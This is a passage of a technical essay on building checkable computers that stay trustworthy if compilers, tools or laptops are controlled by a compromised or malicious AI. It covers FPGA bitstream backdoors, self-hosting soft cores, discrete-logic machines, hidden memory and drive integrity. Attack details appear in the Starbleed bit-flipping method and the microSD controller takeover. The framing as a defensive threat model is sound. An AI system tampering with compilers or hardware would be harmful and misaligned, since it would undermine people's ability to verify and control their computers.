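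A defender can look for such a backdoor without the compiler's source code. Ender and colleagues point out that the part of a bitstream that configures the grid is the netlist in another format. A defender who knows the format can use a program to convert the bitstream back into a netlist, then run the same equivalence check against the RTL as for an ordinary chip. Xilinx keeps this part of the format secret, but the Prjxray project has been working it out.

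Some bits remain unexplained. Huang argues that people can at least notice a newly activated feature when a bit that is normally 0 becomes 1. This works if the normal values come from a clean compiler, but a bit that a tampered compiler had always set would look normal. A defender would be safer using bitstreams made and stored years before the incident as the reference.

The Spartan-7 has another weakness, which its discoverers named Starbleed. Xilinx lets owners encrypt a bitstream so that nobody can copy or alter it, and Precursor uses this to protect its keys. The encryption works on blocks of data in a chain:

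Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Here Cᵢ is an encrypted block, D is decryption with the secret key, and Pᵢ is the decrypted block. ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. An attacker without the key can therefore change a bit of one decrypted block by changing the same bit of the encrypted block before it.

Ender and colleagues used this to alter a command in the bitstream so that the chip wrote 32 decrypted bits into a register that keeps its contents through a reset. The chip's integrity check then failed and the chip reset itself, but a second bitstream could still read the 32 bits. By repeating this, they recovered the complete bitstream of a mid-sized chip in 3 hours and 42 minutes. They could also forge bitstreams that the chip would accept.

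Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020) lists all four families in Xilinx's 7 series (Spartan, Artix, Kintex and Virtex) as affected. The flaw can only be removed by replacing the chip. Xilinx's later UltraScale chips don't have it. Researchers have since fed malformed bitstreams to Xilinx chips and found more undocumented behaviour, including crashes that freeze the whole FPGA and another flaw that no update can fix.

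Starbleed defeats a device's bitstream encryption, but it doesn't alter the silicon. An attacker still has to reach the chip's configuration port, in person or through a networked controller connected to it. According to Halfacree, in *'Bunnie' Huang Dives Deep Into the Security of the RISC-V-Powered Precursor*, Precursor's owner can create a new key, blow a fuse that blocks other ways of starting the device, and pour epoxy over the circuit board after inspecting it. A defender with no secrets in the bitstream doesn't need encryption, because it is enough to read the flash chip with a separate device and compare its contents with a trusted copy.

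### A computer that can rebuild itself

Somlo set out to build a computer whose behaviour follows entirely from source code that people can read. It also had to be self-hosting, meaning that it could run every tool needed to make new versions of its own software and processor, with only the silicon coming from outside.

The computer uses the largest ECP5 on a commercial circuit board with 512 megabytes of memory. Its soft core is Rocket, an open 64-bit RISC-V processor, which runs at 50 MHz. LiteX, an open framework, supplies the memory controller and other connections. The computer runs Fedora, a full version of Linux. *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down* (Somlo, 2023) describes it as the slowest and most memory-constrained computer that can still start Fedora 37.

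The first version of the software has to come from some other computer, whose compiler might be malicious. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that a compiler can insert a backdoor into programs and also into every new copy of itself, even if its source code is clean. Somlo (2020), in *Toward a Trustable, Self-Hosting Computer System*, therefore begins with a test that David A. Wheeler devised:

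1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code twice, once with the suspect compiler and once with an unrelated one. The two resulting programs will differ in their details but should behave identically.
2. Use each of these programs to compile the same source code again. If neither compiler has been tampering, the two new programs must match bit for bit.

The test does not detect a backdoor that both compilers contain, so after a widespread AI compromise, the unrelated compiler should be an old copy from offline storage. Once the compiler passes, an ordinary PC builds the chip design tools, the operating system and the bitstream. The new computer can then rebuild all of them itself.

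*Fedora on Litex+RocketChip, Self-Hosting Demo* (Somlo, 2023) records a session of 4 hours and 45 minutes in which the computer started Fedora, downloaded and installed the design tools, and built a small bitstream that makes the board's lights blink. The file's checksum matched that of the bitstream shown working on the board in a separate video. The match confirms that the computer itself built the working file. It doesn't show whether another computer would have produced the same file, which a defender would also want to know.

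Rebuilding the computer's own bitstream is a much bigger job, which FOSDEM's abstract of the talk describes only as slow. An Intel laptop builds the blinking-light bitstream in about ten seconds, while the soft core took between 50 and 90 minutes, or 300 to 540 times as long. The laptop takes about half an hour to build the full bitstream, so at the same ratio the soft core would need six to eleven days. This estimate assumes the job fits into 512 megabytes. If it doesn't, the computer would have to move data to and from its memory card, and the job could take far longer.

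Somlo's earlier tests compare Rocket with other processors. CoreMark measures general whole-number work, and Linpack measures calculations with decimals, here in thousands per second.

| Processor | Clock (MHz) | CoreMark | Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket in an FPGA, LiteX version | 60 | 104 | 79 |
| Rocket in an FPGA, lowRISC version | 50 | 104 | 4,492 |
| Intel Pentium | 133 | 283 | 8,923 |
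| SiFive's RISC-V chip | 1,400 | 2,080 | 88,496 |
| Intel Xeon, one core or more | 2,400 | 12,489 | 1,618,198 |

The Pentium is a little under three times as fast as Rocket on CoreMark, which would put Rocket at roughly 60 VAX MIPS on the Dhrystone scale. The lowRISC version of Rocket, which has a better cache, is 57 times as fast as the other version on Linpack, so much of the other version's slowness came from an immature design and not from the FPGA. Rocket's clock is close to Basilisk's 62 MHz. A soft core in a 40 nm FPGA is thus about as fast as a purpose-built open chip at 130 nm, and a defender can have the soft core the same day.

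Larger FPGAs could do better. Somlo had fitted eight Rocket cores running at over 100 MHz onto a big Xilinx chip with 8 gigabytes of memory, but only with Xilinx's closed tools. Halfacree reported in *YosysHQ Celebrates a Major Milestone for Open Source FPGA Tooling* that open tools have since added support for NanoXplore's NG-Ultra, which has more than 500,000 LUTs, about six times as many as Somlo's chip. The NG-Ultra is made for spacecraft, so few defenders would have one.

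Linux also runs on much smaller FPGAs. In April 2026 the hobbyist 14sea got it running in about four days on an Altera chip with roughly 6,000 logic elements, then used an AI model to help work out the chip's closed format. This seems a reasonable task for an AI that nobody fully trusts, because people can test its description of the format by changing one bit at a time and observing what the chip does.

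### FPGAs with a published layout

Nobody outside the manufacturer can compare a Spartan-7 or an ECP5 with its layout. Outsiders could do this with an FPGA made with an open process kit, and the factory still wouldn't know what the owner planned to build.

Several designs exist, all of them small. The table counts lookup tables, except for the second row, where the designer counts logic cells.

| Design | Process kit | Size |
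|---|---|---|
| Ophelia | GF180MCU | 112 |
| FABulous FPGA by mole99 | GF180MCU | 480 |
| Aegis Luna 1 | GF180MCU | about 760 |
| Aegis Terra 1 | SKY130 | about 2,880 |
| Lattice ECP5, largest version | closed | 84,000 |

*Ophelia eFPGA* was a test project for one of the early shuttle runs. FABulous, a program from the University of Manchester, generates an FPGA's layout from a simple description. Designers have used it for more than a dozen chips at nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm. The designer mole99 used it for an FPGA on the first wafer.space run and has received the finished chips. Tiny Tapeout reports in *wafer.space GF180* that its chip from wafer.space works, which is a good sign for the process.

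Aegis is the most complete attempt, with the FPGA's layout and all the software for using it in one project. OSHWA certified it as open hardware on 23 April 2026 (OSHWA, *Aegis*, 2026). Its designer, Tristan Ross, called Terra 1 a "good enough" first generation in an online discussion (rosscomputerguy, *Aegis*). It can't yet connect to the fast DDR memory chips that ordinary computers use.

These FPGAs could hold only the simplest processors. SERV, a RISC-V core that saves space by handling one bit at a time, needs a few hundred LUTs, so it should fit into Luna 1 or Terra 1. Most of its instructions take more than 32 clock cycles. Terra 1's memory blocks hold only 16 kilobytes in total, and Luna 1's hold 5.

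An open FPGA also uses silicon very inefficiently. Luna 1 fills a wafer.space slot of about 20 mm². KianV, a purpose-built processor that can run Linux, fits in a slot of the same size in the same process. At Luna 1's density, an FPGA as large as Somlo's would cover about 2,200 mm², more than a factory can normally print as one chip. A defender with access to an open process usually gains more by making a processor directly and inspecting it. An open FPGA makes more sense for a small, sensitive part of a computer, such as the circuit that stores keys, where a defender might want both a published layout and a secret arrangement.

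### How many FPGAs are available

Manufacturers don't publish how many FPGAs they have sold, so any total is a rough estimate. Ender and colleagues report that Xilinx had half the market and that the 7-series brought in around 35% of its revenue in 2018. Xilinx's revenue that year was about $2.5 billion, so the 7-series brought in nearly $900 million. If the average chip sold for between $50 and $200, Xilinx sold roughly 4 to 18 million 7-series chips that year. If makers and distributors keep about three months of sales in stock, they would hold between one and four million chips.

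The number in use must be much larger, since the 7-series has been on sale for well over a decade and FPGAs often stay in service for decades. Ten years at the 2018 rate would give roughly 40 to 180 million. These chips are used in phone masts, factory controls, medical devices and data centres, as well as on boards for students and hobbyists.

A used FPGA is easier to wipe than a used computer. The configuration disappears when the power goes off, and the owner can erase or replace the flash chip that stores the bitstream. Only the fuses and any stored keys remain. Many of these chips predate recent AI systems. Unlike an old Pentium, an old FPGA can be reconfigured with a new processor design when someone finds a fault in the previous one.

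Most of these FPGAs would still be hard to reuse. A soft core that runs Linux needs a memory chip, and somebody has to work out which of the FPGA's pins lead to it on each type of board. Removing an FPGA from a phone mast also puts the mast out of service. If one board in ten had suitable memory and an accessible configuration port, that would leave between 4 million and 18 million candidates, but the one-in-ten figure is a guess.

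Boards for hobbyists and students are the best place to start, because they come with published circuit diagrams and instructions for installing a soft core. Companies are still releasing new boards with the ECP5. CNX Software's *Icepi Zero* (2025) describes one the size of a Raspberry Pi Zero, with 24,000 LUTs and 32 megabytes of memory, which is enough for a small Linux system, though not for Fedora. A government could buy several thousand such boards for less than the price of one electron microscope and store them unopened, with the instructions on paper and the bitstreams on write-once discs.

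## Computers built from discrete logic

An inspector needs an electron microscope to see the circuits of most FPGAs. A computer wired from separate transistors, or from small chips with a few gates each, has most of its circuits on the outside, so the owner can trace each wire by eye and measure it with a voltmeter. Hobbyists still build such machines, and the makers of the world's fastest computers did too until the late 1970s.

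### From gates to an instruction

An adder works through two binary numbers one bit at a time, starting from the right. At each position it takes a bit from each number, a and b, and the carry c from the position before:

sum = a ⊕ b ⊕ c

carry = ab + c(a ⊕ b)

Here ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ, ab means "a and b", and + means "or". Five gates can do this for each bit, so an adder for 8-bit numbers needs about 40. Newman's *Cost & Materials* lists the boards of the Megaprocessor, a room-sized computer made of separate transistors. Its 8-bit adder board has 302 transistors, but most of them probably drive the board's 187 indicator lights.

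A flip-flop has two gates at its core, each with its output connected to an input of the other, so that they hold each other in one of two states. A few more gates make the flip-flop change state only when the clock ticks. Eight flip-flops on the same clock signal form an 8-bit register.

The computer also needs a way to select which register feeds the adder and where the result goes. Many designs store these settings in a memory chip. The current instruction's code and a step number form the chip's address, and each output bit switches one part of the machine on or off.

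Suppose a 6502-style machine has 12 in its main register, the accumulator, and has just fetched an instruction to add the next number in the program, which is 5. Drass (2020), in *100MHz TTL 6502*, writes an addition like this as two control steps:

1. The memory puts the 5 on the data wires. The adder's input registers take in the 12, the 5 and any carry left by an earlier instruction. The program counter, which holds the address of the next item in the program, goes up by one.
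2. The adder's output, 17, goes into the accumulator. Meanwhile the memory delivers the code of the next instruction, and the program counter goes up again.

The clock can't tick until the slowest part of a step has finished. In the second step, that is usually the carry, which may have to pass through all eight positions before the last bit of the sum is correct.

### What hobbyists have built

| Machine | Main parts | Clock | Instructions per second | Time to build | Cost |
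|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigatron | 34 logic chips | 6.3 MHz | 6.3 million | 6 weeks | €100 as a kit |
| Magic-1 | over 200 chips | 4.09 MHz | roughly 0.3 million | about 3 years | – |
| Pineapple ONE | over 230 chips | 0.5 MHz | at most 0.5 million | about 2 years | – |
| MOnSter 6502 | 3,218 transistors | 0.05 MHz | about 12,000 | 6 months to design | $2,000 to $4,000 |
| Megaprocessor | 42,300 transistors | 0.02 MHz | under 20,000 | about 4 years | £40,000 |

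Marcel van Kervinck designed the Gigatron, an 8-bit computer with 930 gates outside its memory chips. According to *Gigatron TTL microcomputer* (2020), its sellers had sold 1,000 by May 2020 and then published everything needed to make more. The Gigatron completes an instruction on every clock tick, but the instructions are very simple. Its processor also has to draw the screen and produce the sound, which leaves less time for other work.

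Bill Buzbee's Magic-1 is closer to a conventional computer. It runs Minix, a small relative of Unix, for several users at once. According to Homebrew CPU, the site that documents the project, Magic-1 also serves its own web pages, and a student in Malaysia built a copy as a school project. The speed in the table is an estimate based on DeviceGuru's *DIY CPU Demo'd Running Minix*, which puts Magic-1 in the same range as Intel's 8086 of 1978.

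Pineapple ONE has a 32-bit RISC-V processor, so ordinary compilers can produce programs for it. In *Pineapple ONE*, Szkandera (2021) describes building the computer at the age of 19 and giving it half a megabyte of memory for programs and another half megabyte for data.

The two machines made of separate transistors are far slower. Eric Schlaepfer's MOnSter 6502 copies the 6502 chip transistor by transistor on a 12-by-15-inch board, and runs at about a twentieth of the original's speed. A transistor switches only after its input has charged, and the inputs of separately packaged transistors need much more charge than those on a chip. The Megaprocessor runs at up to 20 kHz, but Elektor's *Record 10 meter wide 16 bit megacomputer from discrete parts* gives 8 kHz as typical. It cost £40,000, of which only about £2,000 went on transistors, £14,000 on circuit boards and £5,000 on connectors.

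Computers built from small modern logic chips can run considerably faster than any machine in the table. Hackaday's *This 6502 Made From 74 Series Logic Can Run At 20 MHz* (2018) describes a 6502 built from a fast family of logic chips. It can plug into an old home computer in place of the original processor. The team behind it next aimed for 100 MHz. In tests on small boards, Drass got a carry through eight positions in 6.25 nanoseconds, just within the 6.5 that a 100 MHz clock would allow. The project's 2020 logs cover only these test circuits and the plan for the rest.

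### The limit that industry reached

| Machine | Built from | Clock | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC 6600 (1964) | 400,000 transistors | 10 MHz | 3 million instructions a second | about 30 kW |
| Cray-1 (1976) | over 200,000 chips | 80 MHz | 160 million calculations a second | 115 kW |
| VAX-11/780 (1977) | small logic chips on more than 20 boards | 5 MHz | about 0.5 million instructions a second | about 6 kW |

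The CDC 6600 was almost ten times as fast as any earlier computer, according to Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign*, and Control Data sold about 100 of them. IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., complained in a memo that a laboratory of 34 people, "including the janitor", had overtaken his company. Of those 34, 14 were engineers and four were programmers, according to Dr. Dobb's. A small team can therefore design a very fast computer from simple parts, though Control Data needed many more people to assemble the 6600.

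The Gigatron executes about twice as many instructions per second as the 6600 did, but it handles 8 bits at a time and the 6600 handled 60. The 6600 also had ten units for arithmetic and other operations, several of which could work at once. It multiplied two decimal numbers in a microsecond, as Bell notes, while the Gigatron has no multiplication circuit.

Digital Equipment's VAX-11/780 was the reference machine for VAX MIPS scores. Joel Emer and Douglas Clark later measured an average of 10.6 clock ticks per instruction on it, or about half a million instructions per second. People often described it as running one million instructions per second because its instructions were unusually powerful.

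The Cray-1 is the best evidence that simple parts can make a powerful computer. It used only three main types of chip, which the University of Edinburgh's *Cray Technology* lists as a 64-bit register chip, a 1,024-bit memory chip, and a logic chip with just two NAND gates. Of its roughly 200,000 chips, about 74,000 went into a full memory of about a million 72-bit words. That leaves roughly 126,000 for the processor, or about a quarter of a million gates if nearly all of them were logic chips. Basilisk, the open chip that runs Linux, has more than four times as much logic but a clock speed of 62 MHz, compared with 80 MHz for the Cray-1.

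The Cray-1 cost up to $10 million. A later version had 3,400 circuit boards and more than 60 miles of wire, according to Cray Research's sales brochure *Cray 1S*. A government could probably build something similar again, but it would take years and enough skilled assemblers to staff a factory. In that time, a defender could have open chips made instead.

### Wires, heat and bad connections

*Design of a Computer* (Thornton, 1970), a book by one of the 6600's designers, gives a signal delay of about 1.3 nanoseconds per foot for the wires within one section of the machine. These wires could be five feet long, so a signal might spend 6.5 nanoseconds in the wire, compared with three to five in a gate. Sending a pulse from one section to another took 25 nanoseconds, a quarter of a clock cycle.

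Cray's engineers kept every wire in the Cray-1 to three feet or less, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer*. At the signal speed Thornton gives, a signal takes about 4 nanoseconds of the 12.5-nanosecond cycle to travel three feet. Each input connected to the wire delays the signal further, because the driving gate has to charge them all. Drass calculates that ten inputs and six inches of wiring would add 2.5 nanoseconds, a quarter of the cycle at 100 MHz.

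Packing the parts closer together is the obvious remedy, but it makes them harder to cool. Thornton shows that engineers were increasing the number of gates per cubic foot faster than they were reducing the power per gate. The 6600's designers therefore ran pipes of Freon, a refrigerant, through the metal bars that held its circuit modules. They also had to control the room's humidity to keep dew off the bars. A machine like the Gigatron avoids these problems because it uses only 2.5 watts.

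More parts also mean more places for a fault. Newman made 272,300 solder joints by hand for the Megaprocessor. If one in 10,000 had been bad, he would have had about 27 faults to find. Transistors in the 6600 also failed in use. Thornton gives a rate that implies one failure about every 26 days among 400,000 transistors, but elsewhere puts the average interval at more than 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. The connections between parts failed more often than the transistors did.

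Some faults appear only at higher clock speeds. In Homebrew CPU's *Bring up* (2004), Buzbee describes a test that mostly ran properly below 1 MHz but failed at once at 2.4 MHz. He also describes spending several sessions looking for bent pins and loose chips. Szkandera tested every board of Pineapple ONE separately, then needed about five months to get them working together. The finished machine still makes errors above 500 kHz. One reader blamed the adder, in which a carry has to pass through seven memory chips at 70 nanoseconds each. The total is 490 nanoseconds, about a quarter of the 2,000 available at 500 kHz, so something else must be slowing the machine too. Szkandera suspects unwanted electrical effects in the stack of boards.

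### Checking a chip with four gates

The Gigatron's logic chips typically have no more than 10 to 20 gates each, according to Gigatron's *Breadboard color computer from TTL*. A common type has four NAND gates with eight inputs in total, and so 2⁸, or 256, input combinations. A 4-bit adder chip has nine inputs and 512 combinations. A person with nine switches and five lamps could test all 512 in about an hour without a computer, at seven seconds each.

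Registers take longer to test because their outputs depend on what they already hold. An 8-bit register with an enable switch can hold any of 256 values and receive any of 512 combinations of inputs, so there are 131,072 cases to test. A simple automatic tester that tries 1,000 a second would finish in just over two minutes. Szkandera used an Arduino, a small microcontroller board, to test whole boards for hours at a time. A defender would have to trust the Arduino too, or build the tester from gates that someone had already checked by hand.

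An exhaustive test shows that a chip behaves correctly during the test, but it can't rule out hidden memory that would change the chip's behavior after, say, a million clock ticks. A microcontroller costs well under a dollar and fits in a gate chip's package, so a forger could program one to imitate the gates. No such fake gate chip seems to be on record, but in 2014 the chip photographers at Zeptobars opened a counterfeit USB adapter chip and found a microcontroller programmed to imitate the genuine one.

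The owner can detect a crude imitation by measuring its response time with an oscilloscope. A real gate responds within about ten nanoseconds, while a cheap microcontroller has to run several instructions first and might take a hundred nanoseconds or more. But a forger with access to a chip factory could put real gates and a hidden processor on the same piece of silicon, and that chip would pass both tests.

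To find that, an inspector has to open some of the chips. The older types have features several micrometres across, so an ordinary microscope shows every transistor, and a processor with its memory would look nothing like four gates. The Gigatron uses about a dozen types of logic chip. Opening 300 of each type would give a 95% chance of finding a fake if fakes make up 1% of the supply. That would use 3,600 chips, which at 50 cents and ten minutes' work each comes to $1,800 and 600 hours.

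Random placement helps here as it does with FPGAs. The Gigatron has six identical counter chips, and its owner can roll dice to decide which one goes into which socket. For FPGAs, *Turtles All the Way Down* also suggests buying the chips in person from shops and choosing among them at random, which works just as well for gate chips.

Old parts offer further protection. One of the Gigatron's makers, known on the project's page as Walter, built a version almost entirely from chips made before 1990. It was slightly unstable, and it needed a newer clock chip and a memory chip from 1991. Walter also built one with Soviet-type logic chips, the newest from 1992, though its memory had to come from elsewhere. A defender could run the same program on both machines and compare the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would need to have tampered with two unrelated supplies of logic chips in the same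 way.

Separate transistors are easier still to check. Each has three legs and no power supply of its own, so a hidden circuit would have to draw its power from the signals, and a simple meter can measure how the part behaves. Not all of the transistors in the MOnSter 6502 are separate, because 630 of them come four to a chip. The Megaprocessor's owner can also watch its circuits at work. According to the Centre for Computing History's *The Megaprocessor*, the machine can run as slowly as one tick every 100 seconds and has a light for each bit of memory.

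### The chips that are harder to check

Most of a Gigatron's transistors are in its memory. A commenter on Hackaday's *How the Gigatron TTL Microcomputer Works* (2019) pointed out that the design saves transistors in the logic by using a huge number in the memory chips. The 32-kilobyte working memory stores 262,144 bits at four to six transistors per bit, which makes more than a million transistors, while the 930 logic gates have perhaps 4,000.

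A low chip count can therefore be misleading. *Novasaur CP/M TTL Retrocomputer* describes a machine with fewer than three dozen logic chips that executes about 3.5 million instructions a second. It has no adder and instead looks up sums in 96 kilobytes of permanent memory. Pineapple ONE's adder is also made of memory chips. A defender should avoid both designs because they do arithmetic in memory chips, which are hard to check, rather than in easily checked logic chips.

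Newman avoided memory chips, but 256 bytes of memory took 27,000 transistors, nearly twice as many as the processor. A more practical precaution is to use a memory chip but connect its address pins in a random order, and its data pins likewise. A working chip still returns whatever the computer stored in it, but a Trojan designed to respond to a particular program would receive that program scrambled. With 15 address pins and 8 data pins, there are about 5 × 10¹⁶ possible orders, and the owner can pick one with dice. The Trojan could still corrupt data at random, but the owner would probably notice by running everything on two machines wired differently.

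The memory that holds the control steps or the first program raises another problem, because somebody has to write its contents. A builder in a Hacker News discussion describes putting the chip into a separate programming device and sending the data from a laptop. An AI that controls the laptop therefore controls the new computer too. The owner can guard against this by reading the chip back with switches and lamps and comparing the contents with a printed list. Checking a control memory with 2,048 steps would take one person about six hours at ten seconds per step. The owner can also enter small programs by hand through switches, as on early computers. The Gigatron does part of its instruction decoding with ordinary diodes, which anyone can see on the board.

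### What such a computer can do

Checking a file's hash is one suitable job, since the answer is short and the owner can compare it with a printed copy. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, splits a file into 64-byte blocks and puts each through 64 rounds of mixing. Each round needs roughly 220 single-byte operations.

Nobody seems to have published a speed for SHA-256 on the Gigatron, but its instruction rate allows an estimate. The machine doesn't keep track of carries automatically and has no instruction for shifting bits to the right, so each byte operation might take about seven instructions. A block then needs 64 × 220 × 7, or about 100,000 instructions. For a file of F bytes, the time in seconds is

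t = (F / 64) × 100,000 / 6,300,000

With its screen switched off, the Gigatron would therefore process about 4,000 bytes a second. A one-megabyte file would take just over four minutes, and a one-gigabyte file nearly three days. The file doesn't have to fit in memory, because the computer can discard each block after processing it.

A 6502 handles carries and shifts better and might need only three instructions per byte operation, at about four clock ticks each. By that estimate, the 20 MHz version would hash a megabyte in a little over two minutes, and the MOnSter 6502 would take about 15 hours.

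Signing messages is also practical with Winternitz signatures, which use only hashing. Most other digital signatures require multiplying very large numbers, which is slow on a machine that can only add. Making a Winternitz key of the usual size takes 1,005 hashes of one block each, or about 16 seconds on the Gigatron, and signing a message takes about half as long. Each key can safely sign only one message, so the owner would need to prepare a supply of them.

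A discrete computer could also run a pump, a valve or a door lock, since these need a decision only every second or so. It would also be good for loading the first program onto a faster machine. The bitstream for an FPGA like Somlo's is about two megabytes, so a Gigatron could check the bitstream's hash in roughly eight minutes and then pass the bitstream to the FPGA.

Designing the next chip is far beyond such a machine. Synthesis for Basilisk needed 7.4 gigabytes of memory, more than 200,000 times what the Gigatron has, and took two hours on a 2.5 GHz processor. The Gigatron runs at 6.3 MHz, so it would need 33 days even if it did the same amount of work per clock cycle. It does so much less per cycle that several years is more likely. Web browsers, video calls and AI models are just as unrealistic.

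## Memory, storage, displays and circuit boards

Every way of building a checkable processor still relies on ordinary suppliers for the rest of the computer. Even the Gigatron needs a memory chip that its owner can't easily check, and most computers also need a drive, a keyboard, a screen and a board to connect them. A keyboard that has been tampered with can copy a message before a trustworthy processor encrypts it.

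Many of these parts contain their own small processors. *State considered harmful* (Rutkowska, 2015), a proposal for a safer laptop, lists places where malicious code could survive a complete reinstallation of the software, including the flash chip that holds the start-up program, the controller for the keyboard and battery, the Wi-Fi module, the disk, and sometimes the battery itself. Having such a part report its own code doesn't help, because that same code produces the report.

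The defender can either inspect each part or contain it by arranging the computer so that a malicious part can do only limited harm. Containment is usually cheaper, but it is much harder with parts that can read and write the main memory without going through the processor, such as graphics cards and many network cards. Rutkowska advises leaving out separate graphics chips.

### Memory that software cannot find

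An owner can clear malicious code from a computer by overwriting all of its memory. To confirm this, the owner can fill the memory with random data from outside and ask the computer for a hash of its contents. Any code that remained would have displaced some of the data, so the hash would be wrong. But code in a few kilobytes of memory that the owner doesn't know about would survive, and could still produce the right hash.

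Huang explains that such memory is easy to hide. A few extra kilobytes would not make a chip like the Baochip-1x any larger, and their power use would be too small to distinguish from the normal variation between chips. A program that tries reading every possible address would miss the hidden memory if the designer keeps it switched off until a register receives a particular sequence of words, which Huang calls a "secret knock". Even a knock of two 32-bit words has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and trying them all at 350 million a second would take almost 1,700 years.

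Infrared imaging (IRIS) avoids the problem because a memory block is visible whether or not it is switched on. Even a tiny block needs circuits to select addresses and amplify signals. The inspector counts the blocks and compares the total with the RTL.

A block's rows aren't visible, so the inspector has to work out how many there are from the list of memories in the RTL. This takes some practice. In April 2026, Huang posted a puzzle on his blog with pictures of seven blocks from the Baochip-1x (bunniestudios, 2026). One answer put the first block at 32 by 16 bits, but it holds 1,024 words of 32 bits.

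An extra row in that block would add four words, or 16 bytes, which is enough for an encryption key. Huang argues that an attacker who can only edit the design files would probably be caught, because the block's address circuits are fully used and a 1,025th word would need another level. Even an attacker inside the factory would have to find room for the logic that uses the row.

Readers on Hacker News suggested that a backdoor could also hide in the bits used for error correction. Many of the chip's memories store 36 bits for every 32 bits of data and use the other four to correct errors. In a block of 32,768 words, those extra bits add up to 16 kilobytes. Huang replied that an owner can disturb the memory with a laser and confirm that the chip corrects the error. A backdoor might still turn error correction off later, but it would need eight reads to assemble each 32-bit word, which should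 noticeably affect the chip's timing and power use. The readers also asked about the spare rows that some memories include for repairs. This chip has none, and Huang said the images confirm it.

### Static and dynamic memory

All of this applies to static memory, which typically uses six transistors per bit and can share a chip with the processor. Dynamic memory uses one transistor and one capacitor per bit. It is far denser, but the capacitors leak charge, so the chip must rewrite every bit many times a second. Manufacturers make it with specialised processes, so it usually comes as a separate chip with a secret layout. Repeatedly reading one row of a dense dynamic chip can also flip bits in neighbouring rows, and an attacker's program can exploit this even if nobody tampered with the chip.

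Precursor uses 16 megabytes of static RAM as its working memory. bunniestudios' *Guided Tour of the Precursor Motherboard* gives three reasons. The connection to a dynamic chip would have more than doubled the power the device uses when it is on. A small memory also forces programmers to write simple code that a few people can audit. Huang also hopes to eventually fit the whole trusted part of the computer onto one chip, and estimates that 4 to 16 megabytes of memory would be practical at 28 or 40 nm.

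A computer that needs hundreds of megabytes must use dynamic memory, but its processor can check what the memory returns. *MGX* (2020), a paper on protecting the memory of data-heavy processors, describes the usual method, which combines a secret key with a tree of hashes. The processor needs a special circuit for this because software would be too slow to check every memory access. The same method works for drives, where software is fast enough.

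### Drives and memory cards

Flash memory is full of defects, so every memory card contains a controller that works around them. According to bunniestudios' *On Hacking MicroSD Cards*, some of these controllers run at nearly 100 MHz, a faster clock than Basilisk's, and add 15 to 30 cents to the cost of a card. In 2013 Huang and Cross showed how to take over one make of controller. They sent it a command that the standard reserves for manufacturers, followed by the letters A, P, P and O, and the card then accepted the next 512 bytes and ran them as a program. Shopkeepers in China were already loading software onto cards to make them report more capacity than they had.

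USB sticks and solid-state drives have similar controllers, and there is no standard way to inspect the code they run. A defender should therefore assume that any drive is malicious. *Efficient Storage Integrity in Adversarial Settings* (Burke, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a drive could alter, swap or drop data, or return an old copy.

Encryption stops the drive from reading the data, as long as the key never leaves the trusted part of the computer, but it does not by itself stop the drive from changing the data. Ordinary disk encryption keeps each sector (typically 512 or 4,096 bytes) the same length, which leaves no room for a code to detect changes. If the drive alters an encrypted sector, the computer decrypts it to garbage, which a person may not notice.

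Authenticated encryption adds a short tag to each sector. The computer calculates the tag from the encrypted data, the sector's number and a secret key, and recalculates it on every read. A drive without the key can't produce a valid tag for altered data, and because the tag depends on the sector's number, the drive can't swap two sectors undetected. Brož, Patočka and Matyáš added this to Linux for ordinary drives and describe it in *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (2018). Storing 28 extra bytes for each 4,096-byte sector takes up 0.68% of the drive.

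Precursor protects its own storage in much the same way. Betrusted's *Basis Internal Structure* says each 4,096-byte page has 4,064 usable bytes, and the rest hold the tag and record-keeping. Betrusted's *Security and Deniability* warns that no cryptographer has formally reviewed the design, and that anyone who compares successive copies of the encrypted storage can see which blocks changed. A malicious drive receives every write as it happens, which always reveals how much its owner stores and when.

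### Detecting old data

In a replay attack, a drive keeps an old sector with its tag and returns both later. The tag is still valid because the computer once wrote that data. The attack could bring back a program with a flaw that the owner has since repaired. Brož and colleagues point out that a drive can also replace its entire contents with an earlier version, and that no computer can detect this without trusted storage separate from the drive.

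A counter is enough to detect an old copy of a small file. The computer raises the counter each time it saves the file, includes the new value in the tag, and keeps a copy of the value in trusted memory. An old copy of the file will contain the wrong value. This doesn't work for a whole drive, because the computer would have to give every sector a new tag after each change.

A hash tree solves this problem. The computer arranges the sectors' tags in pairs and hashes each pair, then pairs up the results and hashes those, and so on until only one hash remains:

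parent = H(left child, right child)

The final hash, called the root, depends on every sector, so changing any sector changes the root. As *On Scalable Integrity Checking for Secure Cloud Disks* (2024) explains, only the root has to be in a secure place, such as a register on the processor chip, and the rest of the tree can stay on the untrusted drive. To check a sector, the computer recalculates the hashes on the path from that sector to the root and compares the result with the securely stored root.

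A one-terabyte drive has about 250 million sectors of 4,096 bytes, so the path is 28 hashes long. If the computer uses SHA-256 throughout, it must process 65 blocks of 64 bytes to hash the sector and another 56 for the path. Protection against replay therefore nearly doubles the hashing. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa proved in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* that no general method can do much better with a small trusted memory.

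Keeping recently used hashes in trusted memory reduces the work needed for most reads, but writes still have to update the tree. On fast drives, Burke and colleagues found that one of the best existing trees cut speed by 67% compared with encryption and tags alone. Their own system checks every read before returning the data but updates the tree in the background, and it kept more than 85% of the speed. The slowdown would probably matter less on a slow computer built from checkable parts, since it could not use a fast drive's full speed.

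The root also has to survive when the power is off. Precursor has battery-backed memory that could hold it. On a computer without such memory, the owner could copy the root onto paper at shutdown, as 64 letters and digits, and type it in at the next start.

Software that reads from the drive must also handle malicious data. FSCQ, a file system with mathematical proofs of correctness, was never intended to run on a malicious disk, so *The Design and Implementation of a Verified File System* (2020) added a hash tree to it. A hash tree doesn't stop the drive from losing or withholding data, so the owner should keep copies on drives from several manufacturers.

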